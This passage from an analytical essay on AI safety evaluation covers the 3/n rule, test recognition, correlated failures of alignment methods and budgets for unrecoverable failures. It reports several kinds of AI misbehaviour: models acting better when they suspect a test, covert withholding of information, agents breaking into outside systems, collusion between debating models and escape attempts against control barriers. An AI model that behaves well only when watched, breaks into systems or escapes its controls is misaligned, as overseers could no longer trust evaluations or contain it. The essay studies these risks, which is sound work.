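A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested whether this recognition affected behaviour. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and the share of tests in which it took them fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that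 belief, and more common when they weakened it. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

The 3/n rule is less reliable when a model can recognise tests. If a model gets through 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule would normally support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognised 90 percent of the trials and behaved well in them only for that reason, just the other 300 are evidence about real use, and they support a rate below 1 in 100. If it recognised every trial, the trials provide no evidence about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

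One commenter on Yudkowsky's post says AI differs hugely from ordinary engineering because cars and rockets do not try to work out whether they are in a test. But Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to do something similar, as American regulators revealed in 2015. The cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran their pollution controls fully only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving.

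AI developers can likewise monitor what their models do in real use. This works for recoverable failures, but developers cannot wait for an unrecoverable one to happen. They can also examine a model's internal activity. In 2025 Jord Nguyen and colleagues found that simple statistical tools could detect from this activity whether an open model, Llama 3.3, was reading a test or a real request. Developers could use such tools to discard the results of tests that a model seems to have recognised, though a more capable model's activity might be harder to interpret.

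Models can also mistake reality for a test, as may have happened in Anthropic's 2026 incidents. An AI that is bad at telling tests from reality is easier to test, but it may do real harm by acting as if nothing is at stake.

### Whether the learning loop can keep up

Congress took 16 years after the Franklin Institute's report to require effective boiler inspections, and American engineers took 78 years to write a full construction code. Many people died because of the delay, but the findings remained valid because boilers in 1852 were still iron vessels full of hot water.

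AI models change much faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 the following February, about one every 12 weeks. The company took about seven months to discover that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. At that pace, it would have released two more versions before completing the first step of the learning loop.

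This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. A new version may differ little from the last, and many lessons apply to every version. For example, closing a gap in a test environment protects against any model that would have used it. The later steps can also be quick, since developers can retrain a model or change its monitoring within weeks of finding a fault.

Christiano thinks that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research. He admits that this does not solve the problem by itself. AI systems might help people find the causes of accidents and design fixes, but governments would still need time to enforce the fixes, and people would need some way to check the AI's work.

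Competition could leave too little time even for fixes that developers know they need. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post describes wargames at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which players act out the arrival of very capable AI. In several games, the AI systems warned that they could not reliably align their successors and asked for more time. The players acting as chief executives refused because they feared a rival company or China would get ahead. A game is weak evidence of what real executives would do, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. But those pauses lasted days or weeks and came after the companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems.

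### Copies and shared faults

A developer can run thousands of copies of one AI model at the same time, and they all share its faults. The copies can therefore fail together when they meet the same situation, as seven Waymo cars did when they entered closed freeway lanes on one day in 2026. Boilers from the same workshop also shared a design, but they rusted at different rates and had different operators, so they rarely burst on the same day. An AI developer can also correct every copy at once, but this helps only if someone is still able to make the correction.

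Developers hope to make up for such faults by using several safety methods together, so that one catches what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the methods failing independently. If they do, ten methods that each fail a tenth of the time will all fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail under the same conditions, all ten will fail together one time in ten, and using ten is no safer than using one.

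Even a rare shared weakness can account for almost all of the risk of total failure. Suppose the ten methods are independent except under one condition, which defeats them all and has a 1 percent chance of arising. The chance of total failure is then about 1 percent, 100 million times higher than if the methods were fully independent.

Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. They find that the methods easiest to add to current models share almost all of their weaknesses. In one of these methods, people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the answers they prefer. In another, an AI gives the ratings. A third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer turned out to be nearly as hard as producing it.

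Other methods have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. This might expose a deceptive model, but it could fail if the two systems colluded. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that are associated with traits such as dishonesty. Collusion would not affect it, but early deception might. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining the two methods, although both depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations.

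Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own, may share the fewest weaknesses with other methods. It would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time, which gives companies a reason not to build it. Dung and Mai based these ratings on their reading of the literature, not on experiments, and describe their analysis as exploratory. It shows where shared failures might arise but not how likely they are.

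### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will allow much the same kind of learning as earlier technologies. They say AI methods can improve suddenly, but they expect that building useful products and getting people to adopt them will take decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

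"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Such failures make hospitals and regulators cautious. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand their road tests only as fast as safety allowed.

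Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution would expose a misaligned AI early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help. They would also limit what each system can do, give it access only to what its task requires, and strengthen the computer networks it might attack.

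They do not think companies will always be careful unless they are made to be. They cite the steamboat industry as one of many examples of companies competing at the expense of safety, and say this race ends once regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. They exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures.

This position conflicts most directly with Yudkowsky's over what good behaviour in small tasks proves. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such behaviour as the normal way for a technology to earn trust. Yudkowsky compares it to a borrower returning ten dollars, which doesn't show that he would repay a large loan. The paperclip robot would fail early in small tasks because it is too literal-minded to hide its behaviour, but those tasks would not expose a system that understood what its owner wanted to see.

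*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply by Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, argued that AI was already spreading quickly, because doctors, lawyers and officials had begun using chatbots at work without waiting for institutional approval. This weakens the claim that institutions control the pace of adoption, although a doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision.

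The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were being tested, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not have prevented the breach. It also fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that the risks of AI will come mainly from its use and not from its development. They do recommend better isolation and restricted access, which might have prevented the breach.

They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled that out. Astronomers could measure the asteroid's path without affecting it. Researchers can study weaker AI systems almost as safely, but they cannot directly observe how a much more capable one behaves without building it.

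### How hard the problem is

Chris Olah's scale of how hard alignment might be doesn't include how many tries people will have. Steam engineers had thousands. The Apollo program could also recover from failures such as the January 1967 ground-test fire that killed three astronauts, after which NASA redesigned the spacecraft and landed on the moon two and a half years later.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger expects developers to succeed at the steam engine level, but he sees too little evidence to rule out the Apollo level. A commenter disputes this, arguing that today's models already provide evidence about the hard parts, because they are intelligent without ruthlessly pursuing a goal. This evidence is some reason for optimism, but it comes from models that people can still mostly supervise.

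A post on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that even the steam engine level could be fatal. In its thought experiment, someone in 1765 has to build the first steam-powered vehicle and will die if anything is wrong with it. Earlier engineers had built only stationary engines, such as pumps, which never needed brakes. The French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle in 1769 and is said to have left out the brakes and driven it into a wall.

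The post describes two ways alignment could fail even if it were easy. Methods that worked on one model might stop working on the next for a reason developers could easily fix, but only if they kept control long enough. Or a company might know what to do and skip it to stay ahead of a rival. The post's author guesses that misalignment would still have a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction even if alignment were easy and its methods carried over to superintelligence. No calculation supports that number, and it is best read as an expression of the author's distrust of AI companies.

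Transformer reports that the researcher David Dalrymple finds present models better aligned than he had expected but still puts the existential risk from AI at at least 5 percent.

### Two failure budgets

Setting separate budgets for recoverable and unrecoverable failures clarifies much of this disagreement. People can accept many recoverable failures if each does limited harm and leads to a correction, but they cannot accept any unrecoverable ones.

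Suppose a model completes 3 million realistic test tasks without a serious failure. By the 3/n rule, this supports a failure rate below one in a million. If people give it 10 billion tasks a year, it could still have up to 10,000 serious failures in that year. That might be tolerable if each one meant some lost files or a wrong payment. Investigators would have plenty of cases to study, and the failure rate could fall along a power-law curve, as it did for boilers and aircraft.

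If people will accept at most a 1 percent chance a year of an unrecoverable failure, and AI does 10 billion tasks a year, the failure rate can be no higher than one in a trillion tasks. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take 3 trillion tasks without such a failure, or 300 years of use with the same model throughout.

A clean record also offers little assurance about the future. After n tasks without an unrecoverable failure, the expected number of such failures over the next m tasks could still be as high as

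3m/n

To keep this below 0.01, m must be no more than n/300. A full year without a catastrophe therefore supports a claim of less than 1 percent risk for only about the next 29 hours. If developers replace the model every 12 weeks and the count restarts each time, even a complete 12-week record supports that claim for only about seven hours. A further problem arises if the failure would kill everyone, because anyone alive to check the record will find it clean.

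None of this shows that the risk is high, because the 3/n rule gives only an upper limit. The true rate could be zero, as Narayanan and Kapoor think possible. The rule supports neither Yudkowsky's pessimism nor a developer's assurance that its model is safe.

The unit of exposure matters here as much as it did for aircraft. If Yudkowsky is right, the relevant unit is not a task but a whole attempt to build and run an AI that could take over. Nobody has yet made such an attempt, as far as anyone knows, so n is zero and the rule gives no limit at all. Estimates then have to rest on judgement. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post guesses that a single critical try, without the pressure of a race, might have a one in three chance of failing. He expects several such tries, as each generation of AI helps to build the next. The chance of at least one failure in k independent tries, each with probability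 p, is

1 - (1 - p)^k

If each try has a one in three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in two tries is 56 percent. To keep the total risk over ten tries below 5 percent, each try would need a risk of about 0.5 percent or less.

Recoverable failures can still provide evidence about unrecoverable ones if an unrecoverable failure happens only when a barrier fails to contain a recoverable one. Suppose a model tries to break out of its controls once in a million tasks, and the barrier fails to stop one in a million of those attempts. The rate of uncontained attempts is then one in a trillion, as required. But by the 3/n rule, showing that the barrier is this good takes 3 million attempts, all contained. At one attempt per million tasks, that again means 3 trillion tasks.

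Developers can accumulate contained escape attempts sooner by staging them, since software can attack a barrier millions of times without waiting for an attack to occur in ordinary use. The results count only if the attacking model is about as capable as a model really trying to escape, and tries as hard. Each repair also restarts the count, as it would have when OpenAI fixed the flaws its own agents had found in its test environments.
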